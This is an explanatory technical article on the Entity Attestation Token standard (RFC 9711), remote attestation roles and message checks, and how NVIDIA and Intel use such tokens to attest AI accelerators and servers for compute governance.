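# The Entity Attestation Token (RFC 9711) and its use in governing AI compute

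## What is an Entity Attestation Token, and what is it for?

An Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is a signed message in which a device reports facts about itself, such as its serial number, its maker and the software it runs. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines the format. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published the document in April 2025 as RFC (Request for Comments) 9711. The designers had phones and small connected gadgets in mind, but NVIDIA's attestation service for AI chips also returns its results in this format.

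An Entity Attestation Token is meant for someone who wants to know which chip a remote machine contains and what firmware (the low-level software stored on the hardware) that chip runs, but can't inspect the machine in person. The machine's owner may have a reason to misreport. For example, a hosting company may have fallen behind on security patches, or an AI developer may have promised to keep certain chips out of a training run. Querying the machine directly doesn't solve this by default, because the owner controls the operating system and can make it return any answer. The answer therefore has to come from a part of the machine that the owner can't alter, with a signature that the owner can't forge.

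This is why people who work on AI regulation are interested in the token. Hardware-enabled governance uses functions in or around AI chips to verify or enforce rules about how the chips are used. Proposals range from reporting a chip's location, one of the uses discussed in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), to halting a computation that exceeds a limit. The demand comes from the lack of independent checks in current rules. The EU's AI Act, for instance, puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical check. A token can at most carry a report that an outsider has some reason to believe, and can't itself count operations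 or stop a chip.

### The parties to a remote attestation

In remote attestation, a device gives a distant party signed information about its own identity and state. The standard vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler et al.), which the IETF published as RFC 9334 in January 2023. It divides the work of attestation into roles. The document is informational and provides terms and a model, but not a protocol.

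One of its seven use cases happens to involve machine learning. A company wants to run its model on a device it doesn't control, so it keeps the model encrypted and releases the key only after the device has passed attestation. Transposed to a rented server with an AI accelerator in it (a chip, usually a GPU, built to train or run AI models), the roles fall out like this:

- The *attester* is the device, here the rented server. It produces *evidence*, a set of claims about itself that nobody has checked yet. A claim is one named piece of information, such as a firmware version.
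- The *verifier* checks the evidence and issues a signed conclusion, the *attestation result*.
- The *relying party* acts on that result. Here it is the company's key service, which either releases the decryption key or keeps it.
- The *endorser*, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the device can collect and sign claims reliably.
- The *reference value provider*, typically the manufacturer again, supplies the values against which the verifier compares what the device reported.

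One organisation can hold several of these roles. If a chip maker endorses its own chips, supplies the reference values and runs the verifier, the relying party has to trust that one company for nearly everything. Each verifier and each relying party also has an owner who configures its rules. An attacker who can edit those rules, or the reference values, can change the outcome without touching the device.

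### One exchange, from challenge to decision

With the rented server as the example, an exchange can run as follows.

1. The server asks the key service for the decryption key. The key service obtains a *nonce*, a fresh random value, from the verifier and passes it to the server as a challenge.
2. A protected part of the server collects claims about the rest of the machine. It reads hardware registers and takes fingerprints of the firmware.
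3. The same protected part adds the nonce to the claims and signs the whole set with its attestation key. This is the evidence.
4. The server hands the evidence to the key service, which forwards it to the verifier without interpreting it.
5. The verifier checks the signature, relying on the endorser for the assurance that the key belongs to a genuine device. It checks that the nonce is the one it issued. Then it compares the claims with the reference values under its policy, which may demand an exact match or accept anything within a range or a list.
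6. The verifier signs an attestation result and returns it. The result may be a bare pass or fail, or a fuller set of claims.
7. The key service checks the verifier's signature, applies a policy of its own and decides.

The verifier and the relying party make separate judgements, and the IETF's charter for its attestation group, *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)*, describes a two-stage appraisal. The verifier may be satisfied that a chip is genuine and up to date, but the relying party may still refuse it, perhaps because it belongs to the wrong customer. The relying party can also accept a device with restrictions. Lundblade and colleagues give the example of a service that accepts payments from a device only up to a limit.

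The nonce proves less than one might think. It shows that the device signed the evidence after the challenge went out, so nobody can pass off an old recording as new. But the claims inside may be much older than the signature, since a device can take its measurements at start-up and store them. Birkholz and colleagues therefore add two intervals and compare the sum with whatever age the verifier will tolerate:

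(time of result − time nonce sent) + (time of signing − time of measurement) < threshold

Suppose the server measured its firmware when it started forty days ago, and the verifier finishes its check two seconds after sending the nonce. The signature is at most two seconds old, but the measurement is forty days old. The verifier can use its own clock to limit the signature's possible age, but it relies on the device for the measurement's age, so it has to trust the device's timekeeping as well as its key. No freshness check can rule out a firmware change just after the signing.

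### Passport or background check

In the exchange above, the relying party received the evidence and sent it to the verifier to be checked. Birkholz and colleagues call this the *background-check model*, after the way an employer checks an applicant's claims with former employers. In the *passport model*, the device sends its evidence to the verifier first, gets back a signed attestation result, and presents that result to relying parties, as a traveller presents a passport at a border.

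The choice of model affects who sees the evidence. Under the passport model, a device can show one result to many relying parties, none of which needs the underlying evidence. Under the background-check model, the evidence passes through the relying party, which may learn details useful to an attacker, such as that a machine runs a weak firmware version. But the passport model leaves the result with the device's operator, who could change the machine after getting a good result and keep showing the old document. The relying party therefore has to enforce an expiry time or demand a fresh signature from the device.

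It also affects what is worth standardising, because every relying party has to understand attestation results, while only the verifier has to understand evidence, which varies a great deal between vendors. A verifier that turns vendor-specific evidence into vendor-neutral results spares the relying party from handling each manufacturer's format and keeping a separate trust relationship with each one. The two models can coexist on one device, and the relying party sometimes runs the verifier on its own machine.

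### Keys that the owner must not hold

Everything described so far depends on the attestation key. The manufacturer sets up this key for a particular device, as Lundblade and colleagues explain, whereas a user or operator sets up an ordinary login key for a user or service. If the server's owner held the attestation key, they could sign any claims they liked, and the signature would be no more trustworthy than the owner's own statement. The chip therefore has to keep the key secret from its owner, which is unusual in computer security.

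That moves part of the risk back to the factory. A manufacturer can generate the key outside the device and copy it in, but then an unencrypted copy exists somewhere, protected either by secure hardware or only by the site's physical security. Alternatively, the device can generate its own key pair and never release the private key. The manufacturer must then check that the public key it endorses came from that device, because an attacker who substitutes a different public key gets a valid endorsement for a fake device.

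A verifier checks a device's software largely through claims that contain *measurements*. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of firmware, software or configuration, taken on the device. The hash is a short value that changes if anyone alters the input. A match with the reference value shows that the firmware is the version the manufacturer listed, but not that this version is free of bugs.

Tampered software can't be relied on to measure itself, so each layer measures the next one before starting it. In the example from RFC 9334, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. Nothing measures the read-only memory, so the verifier has no evidence about it and accepts it on the endorser's word. A component accepted this way is called a *root of trust*.

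Many systems do this work inside, or on behalf of, a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the machine's operator cannot read or alter if it works as designed. The main processor versions are Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA. A TEE can be the protected place where a device collects and signs claims. It can also be the subject of those claims, since a customer will want proof that the TEE is real before sending data into it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the quality of this proof depends on the TEE's implementation, up-to-date reference values and the vendor's attestation infrastructure. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) makes the more general point that attestation changes whom one has to trust but does not remove the need for trust. Someone who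 wouldn't believe the server's owner now has to believe the chip's manufacturer and the verifier. This is often an improvement, because the manufacturer usually has less to gain from a false report about one server than the server's owner does, but it helps less if one distrusts the manufacturer.

### What RFC 9711 adds

RFC 9334 leaves the format of the messages to other documents, and RFC 9711 provides such a format. It defines a common way to write down and sign a set of claims, and a shared vocabulary for claims that many kinds of device need. Its simplest example has five claims: a nonce, a serial number, a manufacturer's number, and the name and version of the software. Both evidence and attestation results can take this form, so a verifier may receive one EAT and issue another.

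The list of things it leaves open is just as important for anyone who hopes to build on it. RFC 9711 prescribes no message flow, so either the passport or the background-check model will do. It sets no rules for the verifier. A claim in an attestation result may be something the verifier checked, something it looked up in a database, or something it copied from the evidence unexamined, and Lundblade and colleagues leave it to each relying party to find out which. (The working group's charter also puts formats for appraisal policies out of scope, so there is no common language in which a verifier's owner could publish those rules.)

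The standard also sets no minimum level of security. Serial numbers must be permanent, for example, but the standard requires no particular defence against an attacker who rewrites one. Tokens from a hardened security chip and from an ordinary phone app can look alike and both comply. A buyer or inspector who knows that a chip issues EATs therefore knows the format of its tokens, but almost nothing about how hard the chip is to fool.

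In RFC 9711, an "entity" is a device, some hardware or some software. It is never a person or an organisation, although the word can mean either in other security documents. For example, the company that operates a website is not an entity, although the machines that run the site can be. In AI, a token can therefore identify an accelerator, but linking that accelerator to the laboratory that uses it requires other records.

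### From phones to a standard

The format began at Qualcomm, which makes phone chips. Mandyam, Lundblade and two colleagues, all listed at Qualcomm, posted a first draft, *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, in May 2018. They had in mind a service that needs to know whether a phone checks fingerprints properly, a distributor of protected content, and an employer deciding whether to let a device hold corporate data. They also wanted the format small enough that a limited version could run in hardware alone, without software. Most of these cases concern a single consumer device. The owner of an AI data center is a much harder opponent, with thousands of devices, physical access to all of them and possibly a large budget.

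The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves IETF documents, set up a working group on Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) in March 2019. According to the IESG's *WG Action* (2019), it did so because PC security modules, the FIDO login standard and Android phones each had their own attestation scheme, with no interoperable way to create and process evidence across manufacturers. The group had taken on the Qualcomm draft by June.

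The IESG first approved the text in December 2023, according to the IETF's log for *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (2024). The draft then waited in the publication queue for another unfinished document that it cited, until the working group removed the dependency and sent the text through review again. The IESG approved it a second time on 8 July 2024. The early implementations listed in the IESG's *Protocol Action* (2024) include code for two Arm security architectures, a FIDO project and Microsoft's Azure Attestation, but no AI accelerator.

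When the RFC was published on 30 April 2025, only Jeremy O'Donoghue of its four authors still listed Qualcomm as his employer. Laurence Lundblade was at Security Theory and Carl Wallace was at Red Hound Software. The title page lists no employer for Giridhar Mandyam, but the IETF's record of *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (2025) had earlier listed him at Mediatek USA.

A companion standard, RFC 9782, *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Media Types* (Lundblade, Birkholz and Fossati, 2025), followed in May 2025. It defines the labels that let web software recognise that a message contains an EAT. The IESG has also approved an extension that adds vocabulary for describing measured components, such as firmware in flash memory or data in a file system. The extension was in final review in July 2026, according to the RFC Editor's *RFC-to-be 10013 (draft-ietf-rats-eat-measured-component)* (2026).

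## How is a token built, signed and checked?

The simplest token in RFC 9711 describes an imaginary device that runs "Acme IoT OS". The RFC shows the token's five claims in JSON, a text format common in web software. The right-hand column below translates them into CBOR (Concise Binary Object Representation), the binary format the standard also allows.

| Claim | In JSON | In CBOR |
|---|---|---|
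| Nonce | `"eat_nonce": "MIDBNH28iioisjPy"` | `10: 30 80 c1 34 7d bc 8a 2a 22 b2 33 f2` |
| Device identifier | `"ueid": "AgAEizrK3Q"` | `256: 02 00 04 8b 3a ca dd` |
| Manufacturer | `"oemid": 76543` | `258: 76543` |
| Software name | `"swname": "Acme IoT OS"` | `270: "Acme IoT OS"` |
| Software version | `"swversion": "3.1.4"` | `271: ["3.1.4"]` |

JSON can't hold raw bytes, so the token represents them in base64url, which uses 64 characters that each stand for six bits. The nonce's 16 characters stand for 12 bytes, or 96 bits. The standard requires a nonce to have at least 64 bits of randomness. With much less, an attacker could collect signed tokens for many different nonces and wait for one of those nonces to come up again.

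The `ueid` is the Universal Entity ID (UEID), a permanent identifier for one manufactured device. Its ten characters decode to seven bytes, 02 00 04 8b 3a ca dd. The first byte gives the identifier's type, and 02 means it comes from the scheme run by the IEEE, an engineering standards body. The other six bytes are a 48-bit MAC address, which identifies a piece of hardware on a local network. A manufacturer can instead use a random number of at least 128 bits (type 01) or a phone's IMEI number (type 03). Random identifiers need no central registry, and duplicates are very unlikely. Lundblade and colleagues estimate that a database of a trillion devices with 128-bit identifiers would run for about 60,000 years before two matched.

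A verifier must treat the UEID as a meaningless string of bytes rather than decode it this way, because manufacturers can switch from one type to another at any time. It reads the `oemid` to find out who made the device. In this example the `oemid` is 76543, the manufacturer's number in a public registry.

The example breaks the standard's own definition of `swversion`, which requires a list with the version first and an optional numbering scheme after it. The example has a bare string, which a strict parser would reject. The CBOR column above uses the list.

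### Two encodings and their signatures

Every claim has a text name for JSON and a number for CBOR, and RFC 9711 forbids mixing the two. The device identifier, for example, is always `ueid` in a JSON token and 256 in a CBOR token. Numbers save space. With the version written as a list in both formats, the five claims take 111 bytes in compact JSON and 59 in CBOR.

The claims then need a signature. A JSON token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), which consists of a header, the claims and the signature, separated by dots. It is signed under the rules of JOSE (JSON Object Signing and Encryption). A CBOR token is a CBOR Web Token (CWT), signed under the parallel rules of COSE (CBOR Object Signing and Encryption). In both cases the signature covers the claims and the protected header that names the algorithm, so altering either one invalidates the signature. In the standard's worked CBOR example, the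 claims take up 58 bytes and the signature 64.

JOSE and COSE also allow a message authentication code in place of a signature, and one of the standard's examples uses one with the key "xxxxxx". The same secret key creates the code and checks it, so anyone who can verify a token can also forge one. A message authentication code would therefore be a poor choice for an inspector and a company that might later accuse each other of faking a token.

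### Claims that matter for AI hardware

The standard defines 21 claims, none of which is compulsory in general. A missing claim means only that the device hasn't reported it. Receivers normally ignore claims they don't recognise, so a chip vendor can add its own.

The `hwmodel` claim, together with `oemid`, identifies a hardware product. It is a code of up to 32 bytes. The manufacturer decides whether each variant of a chip gets its own code or the whole family shares one, so an outsider can't rely on the code to tell two variants apart. A separate claim, `sueids`, holds identifiers that may change when the device changes owner.

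A value of "true" for `oemboot` means that the device started with software authorised by its manufacturer, and that even its owner can't replace the firmware or operating system. A server whose owner can install any version of Linux can't truthfully report this for the whole machine. An accelerator inside the server could, if it runs only its maker's firmware.

The `dbgstat` claim covers debugging facilities, which can let someone inspect or change memory that should be out of reach. It has five levels:

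- `enabled` (0): at least one debugging facility is on.
- `disabled` (1): all are off now, but they may have been on earlier.
- `disabled-since-boot` (2): all have been off since the device started.
- `disabled-permanently` (3): only the manufacturer can turn them on again.
- `disabled-fully-and-permanently` (4): nobody can, including the manufacturer.

Level 1 gives little assurance to a customer with secret model weights on a rented accelerator, because someone could have used the debugger an hour earlier to plant malicious code. At level 3, the customer still has to trust the chip maker.

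A `location` claim must contain a latitude and a longitude. Everything else is optional, including the altitude, the accuracy and the time of the reading, which the device can give as a timestamp or an age in seconds. The position may come from a cache, and Lundblade and colleagues mention delays of minutes, hours or more since the last satellite contact. A valid claim could therefore place an accelerator in Singapore based on a reading taken before someone shipped it elsewhere. The standard doesn't prescribe how the device finds its position.

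Three claims describe software in more detail than a name and version. `manifests` holds descriptions written by the software's maker, whereas `measurements` holds what the device recorded. In one of the standard's examples, the measurements list three operating system files, each with its size and SHA-256 hash (a 32-byte value computed from the file's contents). `measres` reports how measurements compared with the reference values: success, failure, not run, or measurement absent. A verifier usually makes that comparison, but the standard also lets one part of a device check another and report the result. A relying party that reads "success" therefore needs to know whether the verifier or the device made the comparison.

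Some smaller claims help with timing. `iat` gives the time of signing, `uptime` the seconds since the last start, and `bootcount` the number of starts so far. For the server that measured its firmware forty days ago, `uptime` would show the long gap between measurement and signing.

### Machines with several parts

An AI server contains a main processor, several accelerators and network cards, each with its own firmware. The `submods` claim divides a token into submodules, each describing one component. A submodule inherits nothing from the token that contains it, so if the server reports that debugging is off, the receiver must not assume that it is also off on the server's accelerators.

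The standard offers three ways to describe a component. The simplest, for a component without an attestation key, is a plain set of claims covered by the main token's signature. A component with its own key can produce its own signed token, which the main token contains as a nested token. Finally, the main token can hold only a hash of the component's claims, known as a detached digest, while the claims travel separately.

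Nesting one token inside another protects against substitution. Suppose a server has an accelerator with tampered firmware, and its owner has an untampered accelerator in another building. If the server and accelerator tokens are sent separately, the owner can pair the server's token with one from the untampered accelerator. Both signatures will be valid, and the nonces can match too, since the owner can pass the same challenge to both machines. But if the server's attester includes the accelerator's token in its own claims and signs the whole set, replacing that token later invalidates the server's signature.

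The owner could still make the swap before the server's attester signs. If the owner's software carries the accelerator's token to the attester, it can deliver the wrong one, and the attester will sign it. Nesting only helps if the attester receives the token over a connection that the owner can't redirect, or if it has a record of which accelerator's key to accept.

A *detached EAT bundle* packs a signed token together with the claims sets whose hashes it contains. For two accelerators, a simplified bundle looks like this, where N is the nonce:

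```
C0 = {"ueid": <id of gpu-0>, "dbgstat": "disabled-since-boot"}
C1 = {"ueid": <id of gpu-1>, "dbgstat": "disabled-since-boot"}

h0 = SHA-256(C0)
h1 = SHA-256(C1)

T  = signed token with the claims
     {"eat_nonce": N,
      "submods": {"gpu-0": ["DIGEST", ["SHA-256", h0]],
                  "gpu-1": ["DIGEST", ["SHA-256", h1]]}}

bundle = [ ["JWT", T], {"gpu-0": C0, "gpu-1": C1} ]
```

The hash h0 protects C0, h1 protects C1, and the signature on T protects both hashes and the nonce. If someone edits the debug status in C1, the hash of C1 no longer equals h1. If they change h1 to match, the signature on T no longer verifies. The checker also detects a swap of C0 and C1, because each hash is stored under its component's name.

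Untrusted software can therefore assemble the bundle, but it can still damage it. A gateway that adds a single space while reformatting the JSON changes the hash. If the software leaves out C1, the verifier can detect that a claims set is missing but can't recover it.

The arrangement suits small signing hardware, which handles one 32-byte hash per component however long the claims are. But a signer that receives only hashes can't check the claims themselves. In an example from Lundblade and colleagues, a TEE hashes its claims and passes the hash to a separate hardware block for signing. The block's signature shows that it received this hash, but not that the TEE's claims are true.

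### What the verifier checks

The standard contains no checklist for verifiers, but its rules on keys, freshness and digests fit together in the following order.

1. Key. The verifier finds the key for checking the signature. The token can point to it with a key identifier or a certificate, or the verifier can look it up by UEID. A pointer alone is never enough, because a forger can point to the forger's own key. The verifier needs separate grounds for trust, such as a root certificate that its administrator installed.
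2. Signature. The verifier checks the signature and refuses any algorithm outside its approved list. Until this succeeds, the claims are text that anyone could have written.
3. Nonce. The verifier compares the nonce under the device's signature with the one it issued for this session.
4. Profile. The verifier reads the `eat_profile` claim, which identifies the rules that the token follows, and confirms that the token contains whatever those rules require. The same rules fix the permitted signature algorithms, so the verifier has to know before step 2 which profiles it will accept.
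5. Digests. The verifier hashes each detached claims set and compares the outcome with the signed digest. A nested token goes through these checks again with its own key.
6. Reference values. The verifier compares the measurements, and any other claims its policy mentions, with the values it expects.

A verifier that skips one of these steps still accepts every valid token, so ordinary use may never expose the gap. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) describes such a gap in Project Veraison, an open-source reference verifier with a separate module, or scheme, for each kind of evidence. Two of its schemes handle Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), security chips that sign a digest of a machine's measurements together with a nonce. Both schemes checked the signature and the measurements, but neither compared the signed nonce with the one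 Veraison had issued. Anyone who had recorded a passing report could therefore send it again after the machine had changed, and Veraison would still accept it.

This was hard to notice because Veraison's attestation result, which is itself an EAT, contained the correct `eat_nonce` value for the session. Veraison had copied that value from its own records rather than from the evidence.

Sokolov ran one of the two schemes with a software emulation of a TPM and only read the code of the other. The emulation hardly weakens the finding, since the missing check was in the verifier. When Sokolov added the check, a report that passed in its own session failed when replayed in a later one. Three schemes for other platforms already made this check, according to their source code. In July 2026 a maintainer approved a change that makes the signed nonce available for checking, but the change doesn't include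 the policy rule that Sokolov used to check it. The evidence was in a TPM format, so the fault lay in the verifier's code and not in the EAT standard. Anyone who depends on a verifier can easily test for this fault by sending it evidence from an earlier session, which it should reject.

### Profiles and the change of algorithms

Two products can both follow RFC 9711 and still be unable to exchange tokens, for example if one sends JSON and the other accepts only CBOR. A *profile* is a document that settles such choices for a particular use of the format, including the encoding, the algorithms, the method of proving freshness and any required claims.

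The standard includes one profile, for devices with limited resources. It requires tokens to be encoded in CBOR with a single signature, using ES256, ES384 or ES512. The device may choose any of these elliptic-curve algorithms, so the receiver must support all three. The profile requires a new nonce for each request and does not allow detached bundles. It assumes that the receiver already has a database of trusted keys and looks up the right one by key identifier or UEID.

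The nonce is the only claim that this profile requires, so a token with a valid signature, a fresh nonce and no information about the device would comply. A customer who wants firmware measurements in every token needs a different profile with its own identifier, because RFC 9711 treats even a slight deviation as a new profile. Nobody has to register or publish a new profile. That is convenient for vendors, but an outside inspector may receive a token whose profile document is private.

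Profiles also provide a way to replace the signature algorithm. A sufficiently large quantum computer could forge elliptic-curve signatures, so Lundblade and colleagues suggest writing a profile for current algorithms now and deriving a second from it once the post-quantum algorithms are settled. Much of what the second profile needs now exists. *ML-DSA for JSON Object Signing and Encryption (JOSE)* (Prorock and Steele, 2026) defines how both JOSE and COSE use ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme standardised by the US agency NIST. Its signatures take between 2,420 and 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 in the CBOR example above, and Prorock and Steele warn that this may not suit devices short of bandwidth or memory. A few extra kilobytes will make little difference to a data center's network, but they might be a problem for a small signing block inside a chip. *PQ/T Hybrid Composite Signatures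 for JOSE and COSE*, a draft by Prabel, Sun and colleagues (2026), offers a possible intermediate step by combining ML-DSA with an older kind of signature.

Chips already in use are harder to change than documents. An elliptic-curve attestation key can't produce ML-DSA signatures, and a software update can't add the new algorithm if fixed circuitry does the signing. If firmware does it, an update could add the algorithm and generate a new key, but somebody would then have to vouch that the new key belongs to that chip. The chip could prove this by signing the new key with the old one, but only while nobody can forge the old key's signatures, so an owner who relies on this method has to make the change before the old algorithm is broken.

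The move to post-quantum signatures has become more urgent. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public, so the statement isn't evidence that anyone can forge EAT signatures. They also said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. An accelerator that is already installed can make this change by then only if its maker designed it to accept a new key.

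### Claims of unequal strength under one signature

Even when a token is signed with a secure algorithm, the receiver has to judge how far to believe each claim. Under section 9.1 of the standard, the format defines what each claim means but not how secure it is, so that judgment rests on how the manufacturer built the attester and what the verifier checked. Certification can help. The `dloas` claim points to a document that records a certification the device has received, and a verifier must not issue the claim unless the device has received that certification.

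Some claims in a token can also be less trustworthy than others. In one of the standard's examples, a secure key store signs a token that also describes the phone's main operating system, and it puts those claims in a submodule because that system is less secure. An accelerator's token could similarly take the UEID from a fuse set at the factory, the firmware hash from code in read-only memory, and the location from software that the server's owner controls. The same valid signature would cover all three. A verifier that knows how the manufacturer built the chip can give the location less weight, but it has to get that knowledge from somewhere other than the token.

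## How do AI accelerators and servers use these tokens?

NVIDIA's cloud-based Remote Attestation Service checks reports from NVIDIA GPUs and issues an EAT in response. The GPU signs its report in the format of SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a protocol that lets a computer's components identify themselves to one another. The EAT is therefore NVIDIA's attestation result, and the GPU's raw evidence is a separate document that the customer may never look at. On the main server processors, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP sign evidence as vendor-specific binary structures (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026, *TrustMee*).

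### One request to NVIDIA's service

Suppose a company wants to check the eight GPUs in a rented server before it sends its model weights there. The request goes like this:

1. Software on the server takes a 32-byte nonce and asks the NVIDIA driver for evidence.
2. Each GPU signs a report that contains the nonce and its measurements. The driver hands over the reports, each with a chain of certificates that leads back to NVIDIA.
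3. The software sends all of this to the service.
4. The service checks the certificates, including whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them. It then checks each report's signature and nonce.
5. The service fetches the reference values. NVIDIA publishes them in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests, with one file for the driver version and one for the version of the vBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The service compares these values with the measurements in the report.
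6. The service signs an overall token and returns it in a detached EAT bundle.

The overall token has one true-or-false result for the whole request, and NVIDIA puts each GPU's detached claims in a separate JSON Web Token. A company checking the GPUs can read only the overall result, or it can open the claims for one GPU and look up its driver version.

This means the company doesn't need to understand SPDM, but it has to trust NVIDIA for steps 4 and 5. If it wants to repeat the check later, it needs to keep the original reports, because the claims don't include the measurements.

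### What the GPU claims contain

Version 3 of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 claims for each GPU. Of these, 23 have names that begin with `x-nvidia`, which marks them as NVIDIA's own additions. Twenty of the 23 record results from the verification process, such as whether the service could fetch the driver's reference file. The other three are the driver version, the vBIOS version and an optional list of the GPU's links to NVSwitches, the chips that connect GPUs to each other.

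One of the additions, `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match`, records whether the nonce in the GPU's report matches the one sent to the GPU. Sokolov found that Project Veraison lacked this check. A careful relying party should read this claim as well as `eat_nonce`.

The remaining eight claims have no prefix. One of them, `iss`, names the issuer and comes from the JSON Web Token standard. Six have names from RFC 9711: `eat_nonce`, `ueid`, `oemid`, `hwmodel`, `dbgstat` and `measres`. The last, `secboot`, looks like a standard claim but isn't in the RFC. Even where the names agree, the contents can differ:

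| Claim | NVIDIA | RFC 9711 |
|---|---|---|
| `measres` | "success" or "fail" | An array with a separate result for each measured item |
| `dbgstat` | "enabled" or "disabled" | Five levels |
| `secboot` | Whether Secure Boot is on | No such claim; the nearest is `oemboot` |
| `ueid` | A string, with 48 decimal digits in Intel's sample token | In JSON, 7 to 33 bytes in base64url |

The simpler `measres` loses information. If a GPU fails, the customer learns that something didn't match, but not which piece of firmware. (Version 1 of the claims from NVIDIA's remote service did list the mismatched measurements, with both the expected and the actual values.)

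A reader following the RFC should take a `dbgstat` value of "disabled" as level 1, the weakest of the four "off" levels. The GPU may well give a stronger guarantee, but NVIDIA defines only two values, so the token can't show it. A reader also can't treat `secboot` as equivalent to `oemboot`, because NVIDIA's definition doesn't cover whether the owner can replace the software.

The `ueid` in the sample is incompatible with RFC 9711 because its 48 characters, read as base64url, decode to 36 bytes, three more than the RFC allows. None of this affects a customer who uses NVIDIA's own software, but an inspector who wanted to read every vendor's tokens with one RFC 9711 parser would need special code for NVIDIA's.

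NVIDIA's documentation also seems to be out of date. It defines `x-nvidia-gpu-arch-check` as true if the GPU belongs to the Ampere or Hopper generation, but the sample token that Intel (2026) published shows "true" for two GPUs of the newer Blackwell generation.

The list has no claims for the GPU's location, workload or amount of computation. A GPU running a large training job could therefore return the same claims as an idle one with the same firmware, apart from the nonce and the identifiers.

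### From one GPU to a whole server

According to Intel, a GPU can't form a complete TEE on its own. It depends on a confidential virtual machine, which runs inside a TEE on the main processor, so a customer who checks only the GPU leaves part of the system unchecked. The processor's evidence establishes trust in the GPU, and the virtual machine and the GPU then exchange keys for an encrypted channel.

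Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, can check TDX and GPU evidence in one request. It verifies the TDX evidence itself, forwards evidence from up to eight GPUs to NVIDIA, and puts NVIDIA's claims into its own signed token. In Intel's sample, those claims appear without NVIDIA's signature, so the relying party must also trust that Intel copied them correctly.

A data center operator has more to check than a tenant who rents a virtual machine with GPUs, including network cards and the server's own firmware. *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation*, a September 2026 draft by Sun (Microsoft), Krishnamurthy (NVIDIA) and Golizadeh Mojarad (Microsoft), proposes one signed token for the whole server. According to the draft, a server with N devices currently needs N separate transactions, and the verifier has to combine N signed responses to assess the server.

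The token comes from a *lead attester*, for example the server's root of trust. Ordinary software, which the draft calls the collector, does the legwork:

1. The verifier sends a new 32-byte nonce.
2. The collector passes the nonce to every device and gathers the signed evidence, without changing its format.
3. It wraps each piece of evidence in a claims set, gives it a label such as `env.gpu.0`, and computes a 48-byte digest of it with the hash function SHA-384.
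4. The lead attester takes the labels and digests, adds the nonce, its own UEID and its measurements of the server's firmware, and signs the lot.
5. The collector packs the signed token and the claims sets into a detached EAT bundle and sends it to the verifier.

The collector can lose or mislabel evidence, but it can't forge any because it has neither the lead attester's key nor the devices' keys, so nobody has to trust it to keep the content authentic.

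With eight GPUs, the digests take up 8 × 48 = 384 bytes, and the labels and algorithm numbers bring the eight entries to 504 bytes. If each GPU's report and certificates took up 5,000 bytes, another 40,000 bytes would travel outside the signed token, but the lead attester would still handle only the 504 bytes of entries.

The verifier then makes six checks:

1. It decodes the bundle and confirms that the encoding and algorithms are the ones the profile prescribes.
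2. It traces the lead attester's certificate to a root that it already trusts, and checks the signature.
3. It compares the nonce with its challenge, and checks the profile identifier and the lead attester's UEID and measurements.
4. It confirms that the same eight labels appear in the signed token and in the detached part, and recomputes the eight digests.
5. It checks each GPU's own signature and certificates, and looks for the same nonce in each GPU's evidence.
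6. It confirms that the GPU behind each label is the one it expects there.

A dishonest collector could try several things on this server:

| What the collector does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Edits GPU 3's evidence after the lead attester has signed | Check 4 fails, because the digest no longer matches |
| Edits GPU 3's evidence before the lead attester signs | Check 4 passes, but check 5 fails on the GPU's own signature |
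| Sends last week's evidence for GPU 3 | Check 5 fails on the nonce |
| Swaps the labels of GPUs 3 and 4 | Check 6 fails, if the verifier knows which GPU belongs to which label |
| Leaves out GPU 7's claims set but keeps its digest | Check 4 fails |
| Leaves out GPU 7 altogether | All six checks pass |

The last row matters most for counting chips. Sun and colleagues state that the lead attester's signature doesn't prove that the collection was complete. The verifier needs a separate, trusted list of what the server should contain, and the draft leaves the format of that list to another document.

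The token also doesn't show where a device is physically attached, since `env.gpu.0` is only a name the operator assigned. Check 6 would catch the swap described earlier, where an owner substitutes a clean accelerator from another building. It wouldn't catch a case where the owner had moved the expected GPU to another building and relayed its messages. Sun and colleagues leave such relays out of scope and say that a deployment that needs protection against them must add its own hardware or transport mechanism.

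A thief who stole the lead attester's key could forge the server's measurements, the labels and the digests. The thief still couldn't forge the GPUs' signatures, and so couldn't fake a healthy GPU, but could present GPUs from different servers as one machine.

### Profiles for other parts of the system

Several other groups have written EAT profiles for similar hardware. Some of these profiles describe evidence and others describe attestation results, so they overlap less than you would expect from their titles.

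*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri et al., 2026), written jointly by Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, defines an attestation result for a confidential virtual machine with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Under this profile, the relying party should release a secret only if the verifier has established that every component is trustworthy and bound to the others. The profile assumes that nobody adds a GPU later, and that GPUs don't share confidential data directly over links such as NVLink. The second assumption is a serious limitation for AI, because a model too large for one GPU has to run on several that constantly exchange data.

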